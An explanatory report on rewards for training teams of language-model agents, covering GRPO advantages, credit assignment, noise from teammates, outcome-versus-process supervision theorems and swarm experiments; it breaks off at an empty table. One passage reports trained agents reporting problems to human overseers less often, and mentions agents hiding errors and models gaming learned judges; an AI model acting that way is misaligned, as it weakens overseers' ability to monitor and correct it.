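# Intermediate rewards for training multi-agent language-model systems, and whether end-to-end rewards alone suffice

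## Teams of language models and the rewards that train them

A multi-agent system of language models is a group of models that work on one task by passing text, files or messages to one another. Each member, or agent, is a language model acting in a role, with its own context (the text it has in view) and often with tools such as a code interpreter or web search. Until recently, developers mostly built such teams by writing prompts for finished models rather than training the members together by reinforcement learning. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed work on such training up to May 2026 and placed nearly all of it within an 18-month window.

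Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well an attempt went. The simplest reward for a team is a single score for the finished result, given to every agent. Many researchers think this is too little to learn from because it doesn't show what each agent contributed, so they add rewards for individual agents or steps. These extra rewards take work to design and can introduce new problems, and some recent teams of agents have done well with few of them. How many a team needs is an open question, and the answer depends on what the final reward is expected to achieve on its own.

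### Four kinds of team

In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the order of work in advance. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) built one for competition mathematics. A Problem Solver drafts a solution, a Code Executor can check it by running Python, and a Verifier writes the only answer that counts.

A debate has no such division of labour. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of one model answer a question separately, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to revise its own, for a set number of rounds. One question concerned a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 gems and the other 595, the correct total. After reading the other solution, the mistaken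 agent changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was about 82%, compared with 67% for a single agent and 69% for a plain majority vote. The method used only prompting and did not change the model's weights.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents (subagents) and merges what they return. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a commercial example, in which a lead agent analyses the request, works out a strategy and launches several subagents to search in parallel. An orchestrator can also choose the team's members during the task. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, writes their role descriptions and can fire them. The specialists also talk to one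 another on a message board, so these types can overlap.

The fourth kind, a swarm without roles, also has no leader. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) ran several copies of one model at the same time, each on its own copy of the task, with no assigned roles or turn order. Each agent has one tool for sending messages and another for reading them, and chooses when to use either. It never sees its teammates' reasoning or tool outputs. *SwarmBench* (2026) instead defines an "agent swarm" as a team under a single orchestrator, nearly the opposite arrangement.

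Teams also differ in whether their members share weights. Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model for each role, so that improving one agent cannot make another worse. Jha and colleagues, like Zarov and colleagues, use one set of weights for all agents, which differ only in their context, so training one agent changes them all.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts those probabilities.

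1. The model or team makes one complete attempt at a task, a rollout.
2. A program, a person or another model converts the attempt into a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm compares the reward with a baseline. The difference is the advantage: how much better or worse the attempt went than one would have expected.
4. The algorithm updates the weights. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in similar contexts and tokens with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. Tool outputs and messages from teammates stay in the context, but the algorithm does not train the model to produce them.

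The baseline takes some thought. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second model to predict the reward, and this second model is typically about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same prompt and uses their average as the baseline. For attempt $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

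$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. When only the outcome is rewarded, every token in an attempt receives that attempt's normalized reward, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a line of formatting.

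As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, that attempt's advantage is about +2.65. If none succeeds, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

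Moving from one model to a team only requires treating the whole team's work on a problem as one attempt. Jha and colleagues sample eight independent team attempts at each problem and compare them. Every token that any team member produces in a successful attempt gets the same positive advantage.

### A pipeline with a missing file

A second pipeline from Li and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. It works on DSBench, a set of 72 prediction tasks in the style of Kaggle data-science competitions. The Data Engineer cleans the data and saves `X_train.pkl` and `y_train.pkl` for fitting a model, and `X_test.pkl` with the cases to predict. The Modeler uses the training files to produce `model.pkl`. The Analyst loads the model and the test cases and writes the predictions to `submission.csv`, which a program can score against the true labels.

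Suppose the Data Engineer forgets to save `X_test.pkl`. The Modeler notices nothing, because it needs only the training files, and fits a perfectly good model. The Analyst then tries to load the test cases, gets a file-not-found error, reports it correctly and submits nothing. The team's result is zero. If this was one of six failures in a group of eight, a reward for the team's result gives −0.58 to every token of all three agents, the Modeler's sound code included. (Li and colleagues themselves trained the pipeline with a coach, a language model that scores each action.)

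### Names for the rewards

Papers use the vocabulary loosely, and several of the terms overlap.

- An end-to-end reward, or outcome reward, depends only on the final result of the whole system. In the pipeline this is the score of `submission.csv`.
- A team reward is an end-to-end reward that every agent receives in the same amount.
- An individual reward goes to one agent for its own part. Debates on mathematics make this easy, since every agent states an answer that a program can check, and Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, a framework for training such teams, score each debater in that way. The Data Engineer's cleaned table has no answer key.
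- An intermediate reward is any training signal that attaches to a part of the rollout, such as one agent, turn or action. Individual rewards are therefore intermediate rewards too.
- A process reward is an intermediate reward that scores the quality of a step, for instance 8 out of 10 for a sensible way of filling in missing values.

Zhang could assign a reward type to 51 works in the survey. The largest group, 15 works, combined several types of reward, and 10 works relied on a shared team reward.

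Arguments about whether intermediate rewards are necessary often run two questions together: where in the rollout a reward attaches, and whether a person designed it. The swarm of Jha and colleagues shows why they need separating. Its reward is

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The training program computes $R$ once, when the attempt is over, and gives it to everyone, so this is an end-to-end team reward. Yet the token cost is plainly hand-designed. Somebody decided that economy matters and chose the weight 0.25. A learned value estimate is the reverse case: a model trained on many past rollouts predicts, at each turn, how likely the team is to succeed. That signal is intermediate, but nobody had to write down what a good turn looks like.

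"Hand-designed" is a matter of degree, since a person also picks the test that decides success. The useful distinction is between checking the result and adding a term because the designer believes a particular behaviour helps or is desirable.

For both questions, it also matters whether a signal only redistributes the final result or adds information or goals that the result does not contain. Suppose a value model estimates the pipeline's chance of success at 60% when the Data Engineer starts, and at 5% once the Data Engineer has finished without saving the test file. Crediting each turn with the change in the estimate gives the Data Engineer −0.55 and leaves −0.05 for the later turns. These add up to −0.60, which is the actual result, 0, minus the original estimate, 0.60, so the signal assigns the blame more accurately without changing the total.

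A coach that reads the error message and gives the Data Engineer a lower score adds its own judgement to the training signal. It can distinguish a careful failed run from a careless one even if no run has ever succeeded, which a value model that has seen only zero rewards cannot do. However, the coach's judgement may be wrong, and training will then optimize for that mistaken judgement.

Added goals, by contrast, can change which behaviour scores best. Under the formula above, any successful attempt scores higher than any failed one. But a swarm that succeeds 90% of the time and uses its full allowance averages 0.675, while one that succeeds 80% of the time on a tenth of the allowance averages 0.78, so training would favour the less reliable swarm. Whether that is a defect depends on what tokens cost the user.

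| Training signal | Where it attaches | Hand-designed? | What it adds to the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the finished task | whole rollout | only the test | nothing |
| Token cost in the swarm of Jha and colleagues | whole rollout | yes | a goal: economy |
| Learned value estimate | each turn | no | nothing; it redistributes |
| Penalty for a malformed tool call in Zarov and colleagues | one turn | yes | information about an error, and a goal: clean calls |
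| Coach's score | each action | partly, through the instructions to the coach | a judgement of quality |

Papers draw this line in different places. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out how much each agent or step contributed to the result), distinguishes methods that reassign an outcome-derived signal from related ones such as reward shaping, which adds extra reward terms to make a task easier to learn. But it counts process reward models in general as credit assignment. This fits the models that learn their step scores from final results, but it fits less well when a language model scores steps using its own judgment, because those scores need not add up to the result or even agree with it.

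### Three senses of "suffice"

The claim that end-to-end rewards suffice could mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that the rewards measure the right thing, that agents can learn from them with a practical amount of training, or that agents trained on them behave acceptably in the steps leading to the final result.

Training cannot settle whether a reward measures the right thing, because that depends on the designers' goals. Zarov and colleagues note that a shared reward does not by itself favour speed. If one agent working alone and eight working in parallel reach the same score, an objective that ignores time gives the team no advantage. They wanted fast teams, so they stopped each rollout at a time limit and counted only the reward earned by then. Designers must also choose how to combine the agents' answers. Jha and colleagues reward a team for its best answer,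 reasoning that an average would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue for a consensus.

Training can be slow, and therefore costly, even when the reward is exactly right. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. A rollout of a whole team yields a single outcome and, as Li and colleagues point out, can take minutes or hours. Zarov and colleagues compared groups of 16 attempts, with a time limit per attempt that rose from two hours to just over five. For the data-science pipeline, the practical question is how many failed runs it takes before the Data Engineer reliably saves the test file, and whether anyone can pay for that many.

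Conduct is the behaviour that the final score does not measure. An Analyst who hides an error or overwrites a colleague's files may still hand in a good `submission.csv`. *Avalon-M1* suggests that a reward can suffice for learning but not for good conduct. Zarov and colleagues conclude that one advantage for the whole team "is enough" to train useful organisations, but this claim is about learning, and their recipe also contains several hand-set penalties. In their safety tests, the trained agents continued to refuse almost all harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they reported problems to human overseers less often as training progressed. The researchers suspect this happened because training did not reward such reports, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

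## Why one reward for the whole team is a weak signal

The case against training a team only on its final result rests on four claims. Success can be so rare that most attempts provide no learning signal. When a reward arrives, each agent's update depends partly on what its teammates did. A team attempt can take hours and yields only one number. Every agent also has to learn while its teammates are changing. All four claims have some truth, but how much they matter depends heavily on the size of the team and how good its members already are.

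### Rare success

Take a chain of three agents, like the data-science pipeline. Each agent does its part correctly with probability 1/4 if it has usable inputs, and the team succeeds only if all three do. The team's chance is then (1/4)³ = 1/64. GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures, and the probability of such a group is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{64}\right)^8 \approx 0.88$$

If a program could score each agent separately on valid inputs, an agent would have no success to learn from in only (3/4)⁸ ≈ 10% of its groups. The gap matters less as the agents improve:

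| Chance that each agent succeeds | Chance that the team succeeds | Groups of eight with no team success | Groups of eight with no success for one agent on valid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.6% | 88% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 12.5% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 3/4 | 42% | 1.2% | under 0.01% |

Rare success is therefore mostly a problem early in training and on hard tasks. Starting with a model that is already competent in each role avoids much of it.

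The comparison assumes that every agent receives valid inputs, but the Modeler cannot fit a model if the Data Engineer has saved no training files. In ordinary team attempts, the Modeler gets usable files a quarter of the time and does its own part correctly in a quarter of those cases, so about 60% of its groups contain no success. For the Analyst the figure is 88%, the same as for the whole team. Separate scores therefore help the first agent immediately, but help the later ones only once the earlier ones have improved. To reduce the figure to 10% for all three agents, the developers would have to supply correct intermediate files, for instance from a reference solution, which many tasks don't have. A coach can give the Analyst a good mark for reporting a missing file, but that doesn't teach it to write predictions.

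The same calculation applies to a single model on a long task. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans et al., 2026) considers a task with $n$ subproblems, each of which the model solves with probability $p$. If the model is rewarded only for solving all of them, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update shrinks as $p^{n/2}$. The reward is 1 with probability $P = p^n$, so its mean is $P$, its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{P}$, and their ratio is about $\sqrt{P} = p^{n/2}$. For $p = 1/4$, the ratio is about 1/8 with three subproblems and 1/64 with six.

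Fu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on synthetic mathematics problems of increasing length. The outcome reward raised the success rate from 13% to 68% at length 8, but success rates were only 5.6% to 8.4% at length 16 and 5.6% to 9.1% at length 24. With a reward for reaching the intermediate results of a reference solution, the final success rates at the three lengths were 65%, 42% and 19%, slightly worse on the short problems and much better on the longer ones. With a reward from a model that judged whether each segment was logically consistent, they were only 33%, 7.5% and 8%. More frequent rewards don't help much if they don't track progress towards the answer.

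The calculation also assumes a pass-or-fail result. A graded result, such as the accuracy of the predictions in `submission.csv`, lets GRPO distinguish a poor submission from a good one even when neither would pass a strict test. It doesn't help when every attempt scores zero because the file is missing.

### The luck of the other agents

Suppose $N$ agents work in parallel without seeing one another's output. Agent $i$ has weights $\theta_i$ and produces output $a_i$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i)$, and the team earns reward $G$. The expected reward is

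$$J = \sum_{a_1,\dots,a_N} \pi_1(a_1)\cdots\pi_N(a_N)\,G(a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

Only $\pi_i$ depends on $\theta_i$, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Hence

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[G\,\psi_i\right], \qquad \psi_i = \nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i)$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the direction to move the weights to make output $a_i$ more likely. The right-hand side is the update that agent $i$ makes under a team reward, averaged over many attempts. The team reward is therefore unbiased, meaning that on average each agent's weights move in the direction that improves the team's expected result. The same argument works for a chain, where each agent's probabilities depend on the earlier outputs.

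The trouble is in the individual attempts. Let nine agents make equal, independent contributions, so that $G = c_1 + \dots + c_9$, where $c_j$ depends only on agent $j$ and has variance $\sigma^2$. Agent 1's update is

$$G\,\psi_1 = c_1\psi_1 + (c_2 + \dots + c_9)\,\psi_1$$

The last term averages to zero, because $\psi_1$ is independent of what the other eight agents do and has mean zero, since an agent's probabilities always add up to one. But the term is rarely zero in any one attempt. Agent 1's own part accounts for one ninth of the reward's variance of $9\sigma^2$. If agent 1 writes nonsense while its teammates do unusually well, training makes the nonsense more likely. Such errors cancel over many attempts, but agent 1 needs roughly nine times as many as it would with a reward for $c_1$ alone. GRPO's baseline removes what all attempts at a problem have in common, such as its difficulty,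 but not the teammates' luck, which differs between attempts.

The general pattern was known before anyone trained teams of language models. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance of an agent's update approximately as

$$\sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

and conclude that the number of attempts per update must grow with the team. They follow Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, who compared an update based on everyone's actions with one that averages out the teammates' choices. The excess variance grows linearly with the number of agents. A better algorithm cannot always escape this. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case any method that relies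 only on a global reward needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. With local rewards, some methods need a number that grows only with its logarithm.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) tested the effect in language models. Copies of Llama-3.2-3B each answered a school mathematics problem. A router passed on one answer, and only that answer earned a reward. The paper compared the shared reward with a signal that subtracts an estimate of what the team would have earned without the agent's answer. Before training, this second signal had 41% as much noise as the shared reward with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine.

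This made no visible difference to training with three agents. The shared reward raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, and two signals based on individual contributions raised it by 3.3 and 3.4 points, differences small enough to be due to chance. With nine agents, copies trained on the less noisy signal beat copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, four of ten copies trained on the shared reward ended more than five points below the untrained model, while none of those trained on the less noisy signal did.

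The nine-agent test was unusually favorable to the argument because the router picked an answer at random and the agents never interacted. An agent's reward therefore depended on another agent's answer eight times out of nine. Ben-Gal and Tong also found that one of their other signals was less noisy than the shared reward until they added GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which made it noisier. Their results support the claim about noise for larger teams, but give little reason to worry about it in a team of three.

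If nine agents do the same job with one shared set of weights, each attempt supplies nine updates to those weights. Under the additive assumption above, the useful part of the combined update is nine times as large as for one agent trained alone, and the noise is typically about nine times as large too. The ratio of useful signal to noise is therefore no worse than for one agent alone, although separate rewards would make it about three times better. This may be one reason swarms with shared weights can learn from a team reward.

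Low variance does not guarantee a good signal either. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes a toy team in which every agent chooses between two actions. As the team grows, the variance of the update falls, but the probability that the update points in a helpful direction falls exponentially. The variance is low because the update is almost always close to zero, so the agents learn very little from it.

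A related worry is that an agent may free-ride, contributing nothing but receiving the same reward as the others. Zhang's survey of team training describes a shared-reward system that does not directly address this problem. By the derivation above, free-riding under a team reward is a symptom of slow learning. If idleness hurts the result, the average update discourages it, as long as the agent sometimes tries to do the work.

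### The price of an attempt

In his survey of credit assignment, Zhang writes that an agent's attempt typically takes 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information about the whole attempt, and only about 0.12 bits on average when the probability of success is 1/64. It leaves out details such as the pipeline's error message.

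A team with a success rate of 1/64 needs 64 attempts on average to succeed once. That takes nearly 11 hours of running time if each attempt lasts ten minutes, and more than two and a half days if each lasts an hour. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Scoring each step provides more training signal per attempt than scoring only the final result. In the pipeline of Li and colleagues, the three agents can take up to ten turns in total (three for the Data Engineer, five for the Modeler and two for the Analyst), so a coach can return up to ten scores instead of one. Because the scores overlap and some will be wrong, they carry less than ten times the information. Each score also requires a call to the coach, which is another large model.

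The length of each attempt would matter much less if most attempts were informative. It matters because it multiplies the other difficulties. Needing nine times as many attempts is tolerable when each lasts ten seconds but impractical when each lasts five hours. Anything that makes attempts shorter or successes more frequent, such as easier practice tasks, reduces total training time without changing the reward.

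### Teammates that keep changing

An agent's best behaviour depends on what its teammates do, and during training they keep doing something different. Suppose the Data Engineer saves its table under name A with probability $p$ and under name B otherwise, and the Modeler looks for name A with probability $q$. The team succeeds when they agree, which happens with probability

$$S = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

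With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, they agree 18% of the time. Either agent could improve this by adopting the other's habit. If only the Modeler switches, to $q = 0.9$, agreement rises to 82%. If both switch at once, they swap habits and agreement stays at 18%, because each adapted to what its teammate was doing before. If both instead take smaller steps, to $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, agreement rises to 32%.

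Another remedy is to update agents one at a time. Yang and Liu describe an earlier method that does this while keeping each agent's teammates fixed, but each agent must wait for those before it. Kuba and colleagues point out that a value model that takes every agent's actions as input during training also helps. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) proposes stabilising learning by correcting each agent's update for how the collective reward changes with the other agent's behaviour.

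These remedies don't require an intermediate reward, and an intermediate reward alone would not remove the problem. A Modeler with its own score still receives different files as the Data Engineer learns, which also disrupts GRPO's comparisons within a group. Developers could keep the inputs fixed by training the Modeler on reference files, but the Data Engineer may never produce files like those.

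Teammates that change during training can affect what an agent finally learns as well as how long learning takes. If name A led to better final results than name B, the pair might still settle on B, since neither agent would gain by switching alone. The team reward would be higher if both agents used A, but agents that had stopped trying A would never receive that reward.

### When final results contain enough information

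For a single learner, despite these difficulties, feedback on every step is not generally far easier to learn from than feedback on the outcome alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under the conditions of their theorem, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

Jia and colleagues consider a learner that has a fixed collection of past attempts, each with $H$ steps. Each step has a state $s$, an action $a$ and a reward $r(s,a)$. Process supervision records the reward for each step, while outcome supervision records only the total for the attempt. They convert outcome data into process data as follows.

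1. Split the attempts into two halves. On the first half, fit a model of the step rewards, $\hat r$, whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible.
2. Use $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
3. Run any offline learning algorithm that needs step rewards.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total for a way of acting $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the expected total according to the fitted model. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

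$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}$$

where $|\mathcal D|$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward models, and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the recorded data do.

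Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the data come from random choices, and the state records only which step the learner has reached. For judging a policy that always makes the same ten choices, the penalty $C$ is 2, because each of those choices appears in half the attempts. The penalty would be 1,024 if it depended on coverage of the whole sequence, which appears on average once in 1,024 attempts.

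The proof has to rule out a reward model that matches the totals by giving some steps too much reward and others too little. Many different openings lead to the same state, and many continuations follow from it. If the model's errors before that state varied much between attempts, they could not consistently cancel the errors after it, and the predicted totals would be wrong. A model that predicts the totals correctly can therefore only have errors that are nearly constant between attempts, and these still cancel when the learner behaves differently.

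The theorem rests on several assumptions, and teams of language models strain most of them.

- One learner chooses every action. If one treats nine simultaneous agents with two options each as a single learner, random data contain a given combination once in 512 attempts, so $C$ can reach 512.
- The attempts are independent and come from one fixed policy. GRPO instead gathers fresh attempts as the agents change.
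- The data cover what a good policy would do. In the chain of three agents, a policy that always succeeds finishes the job 64 times as often as the recorded one, so $C$ is at least 64. Rare success enters the theorem here, and it burdens the guarantees for both kinds of supervision.
- The future depends only on the current state and action. For a language model the state is usually the whole text so far, which records every earlier choice. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole attempts. In the ten-step example $C$ returns to 1,024. The comparison still holds, but neither kind of supervision comes with a guarantee of affordable learning.
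- The total is the sum of the step rewards, and the true reward function is among the candidates.

The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to a pipeline. A missing file ruins the whole result, so the result is not naturally a sum of three contributions. One can make it a sum by assigning the entire reward to the Analyst's final action, but "process supervision" in the theorem's sense would then be a row of zeros followed by the final result, with no advantage over the final result alone. A coach that detects the missing file provides a different kind of signal, which the theorem does not cover.

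Jia and colleagues analyse step rewards based on estimates of future success. Rewarding each action by its advantage, meaning how much it raises the expected result under some fixed policy, leaves the best policy unchanged. Using the expected result itself as the reward can favour a different policy, and they construct a case in which that policy loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

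A bound that holds "up to polynomial factors" can also allow a large increase in the number of attempts needed. Solving the bound for that number gives a factor of $H^3$, which is 1,000 for ten steps and about 262,000 for 64. This is an upper limit, and the real increase may be far smaller. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, derives a gap of about $n/\ln n$ for learning to check a chain of $n$ reasoning steps. Outcome supervision would then need 6.7 times as many examples as step-level supervision for 20 steps, and 21.7 times as many for 100. Both gaps are polynomial, but either would noticeably raise a developer's costs if each attempt took an hour.

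In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that collect their own data. They proved that outcome rewards are almost as good as step rewards when a single distribution of data could cover every policy under consideration. But they also constructed two-step problems where learning from step rewards takes a number of attempts proportional to $d^2$, where $d$ is the dimension of the reward function, while learning from outcome rewards takes a number that grows exponentially with $d$.

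### Goal or cost

None of the four claims shows that the team reward sets the wrong goal. Rare success, noise and resource-intensive attempts concern how many resources learning takes, while changing teammates concern how stable learning is and sometimes which solution it reaches.

The theorem of Jia and colleagues also distinguishes final results that lack information from training methods that fail to use it. GRPO does not estimate which steps contributed to success, whereas their method does so by comparing many attempts. If their assumptions roughly hold, better analysis of final results could do much of what developers now use hand-designed rewards to do. When success almost never occurs, the results contain little information, so developers need another source of it or an easier starting point.

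## Training on the team's result alone

Much of the case for relying on final results comes from training single language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) used GRPO to train a model called R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but none for the reasoning itself. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

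Guo and colleagues had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They gave three reasons for dropping them:

- General reasoning does not divide into well-defined steps.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Models judge steps unreliably, and people cannot label enough of them.
- A model trained against a learned judge finds ways to raise its score without reasoning better. Retraining the judge takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

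The first reason is weaker for teams, because every message, tool call or saved file is already a separate step. The second depends on the task, since some steps are easy to judge, such as whether the Data Engineer has saved `X_test.pkl`. The third applies equally to teams and single models.

Earlier work on teams in computer games also provides some support. Zarov and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2022 with the strategy game StarCraft, in which agents trained with PPO on the team reward alone performed as well as agents trained with methods designed for credit assignment.

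Jha and colleagues add a more general argument, from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that learning methods that improve with more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human knowledge, for example in chess and speech recognition. Jha and colleagues expect the same of teamwork. If a task needs a leader or a division of labour, they argue, the agents should discover that in training. This is a reason to distrust hand-written roles and hand-designed rewards, but not intermediate rewards in general, because a value model that learns from final results to score each turn is also a general method that improves with computation. Sutton's argument is also about the long run, so it is little help to a developer who can run only a few hundred team attempts.

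### A swarm with one reward

The *s3* experiments of November 2026 are the cleanest test so far, because the swarm has no leader, roles or turn order. A successful team receives a reward of 1, minus 0.25 times the fraction of its token limit that it used. In one of the two tasks, each of four agents may write 8,192 tokens while working and 1,024 for its final answer, so the team's limit is 36,864. A team that succeeds after writing 18,432 tokens receives 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. A team that fails receives 0 however much it wrote. Jha and colleagues penalize token use only on success because penalizing it on failure would reward a failing team for giving up early.

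Private reasoning, messages and calls to read the inbox all receive the team's advantage, with no estimate of what each agent contributed. Useful behaviour becomes more likely only because teams that show it do better, on average, than other teams attempting the same problem.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make the small token penalty affect training as much as success or failure does. If one team in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 whether it used a tenth of its token allowance or all of it. If all eight succeed, four using 10% of the allowance and four using 20%, the rewards are 0.975 and 0.95, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the second four had failed. The agents therefore learn almost entirely from success and failure early in training, but once most teams succeed, they learn largely from the token penalty, which the designers added.

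### Sharing private numbers

In the first task, each of four agents receives a whole number from 1 to 99, written out in English. The team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order, including repeats. Sorting them is easy, but an agent can learn the other three numbers only if its teammates send them.

Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for 200 updates. Each update used 32 problems and eight team attempts at each, or about 51,000 attempts in all. They compared the team reward with two alternatives that used the same number of attempts:

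- With individual rewards, each agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct, less the same token cost.
- With imitation, the model learned to reproduce everything that successful teams had written, redundant messages included. Failed teams had no effect.

They then tested each trained model on 32 new problems, six times each. Teams succeeded 1.6% of the time before training, 93% after training with the team reward, 35% after imitation and 13% after training with individual rewards.

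Only about 3% of attempts succeeded over the first 20 updates, so this was not an easy case for a team reward. At that rate, 78% of groups of eight contain no success, but an update with 32 groups still has about seven with a success to learn from. The team reward worked here partly because attempts took little enough compute to run in bulk.

Imitation did poorly even though it starts from the same pass-or-fail check as GRPO. It treats any team that passes as a good example, including a lucky one that exchanged a dozen rambling messages. GRPO compares that team with others on the same problem, so the updates for habits that successful and failed teams share tend to cancel out.

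At first, about half of the teams included an agent that never sent its number, and most of the rest exchanged direct messages. In a few teams, every agent happened to broadcast its number once. In the first half of training, these teams succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages on the same problem, so broadcasting became more common. In the last 20 updates, teams sent an average of 4.19 broadcasts and 0.03 direct messages. Token use fell from about a third of the allowance to about 3%. Most remaining failures came from agents that received all four numbers but copied one incorrectly.

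The trained model also had a higher success rate than the imitating model in larger teams, by 53 percentage points with eight agents and 18 points with twelve. With sixteen agents, every method struggled.

### Why individually rewarded agents fell silent

Suppose agents A, B and C broadcast their numbers, while D reads them and sends nothing. Only D can submit the full list. With individual rewards, D's behaviour becomes more likely and that of A, B and C less likely. Since all four share one set of weights, every agent becomes a little more like D, until none of them sends its number and each has only its own.

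With a team reward, this attempt gives all four agents a positive advantage, so D gets credit for staying silent. But if D had also sent its number, any of the four could have submitted the list, and the team would have had more chances to succeed. Over many comparisons between teams, sending the number therefore earns more reward than staying silent.

This is a social dilemma: each member does better by holding back, although all would do better if everyone contributed. The training records of the individually rewarded agents fit this pattern closely. Late in training, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did send one. Among teams working on the same problem, those with a silent agent succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. The share of agents that read their inbox before sending anything rose from about 20%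 to 48% by the end of training, whereas under the team reward it fell to 0.4%.

The silent agents planned to send their number in 47% of their turns and mentioned reward or credit in only 1%, so they were not reasoning selfishly. Jha and colleagues also used the same prompt in every condition, so even these agents were told that the team shared its reward.

Interruptions also stopped agents from sending their numbers. The agents began with a long stretch of reasoning, and if a message arrived during it, they often turned to the inbox and never sent their own number. Near the end of training with individual rewards, 54% of interrupted agents sent nothing at all, compared with 16% of the others. Agents trained on the team reward cut their first stretch of reasoning from at least 700 words to 65 and sent their number before anyone could interrupt. The penalty for using tokens may have encouraged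 this, but every reported run included it, so it is unclear whether rewarding success alone would have made the agents as brief.

The experiment shows that an individual reward can be worse than none, but it tells us less about other ways of dividing credit, because the reward it used ignored the main way in which an agent helps its team. A reward based on whether the team would have failed without an agent's number would have favoured sending that number, but Jha and colleagues did not test one.

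### Searching a maze

In the second task, any agent can succeed alone. Four copies of the somewhat larger Qwen3-1.7B look for the exit from a branching maze of 391 rooms, each agent in its own copy of the same maze. Three successive junctions each have three doors leading onwards, so the exit could be in any of 27 places. The shortest route takes 30 moves. A complete search takes up to 780, which is usually more than an agent can make with 8,192 tokens. Messages can help the agents divide the branches and avoid searching a dead end twice.

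Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues trained the models to imitate a script on smaller mazes of 121 rooms. The scripted explorers announced which branch they were taking and reported the branches they had finished. As a comparison without teamwork, other models imitated a script without messages and then trained alone. Jha and colleagues tested four copies of this solo model side by side and counted a success if any copy found the exit.

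| Training condition | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
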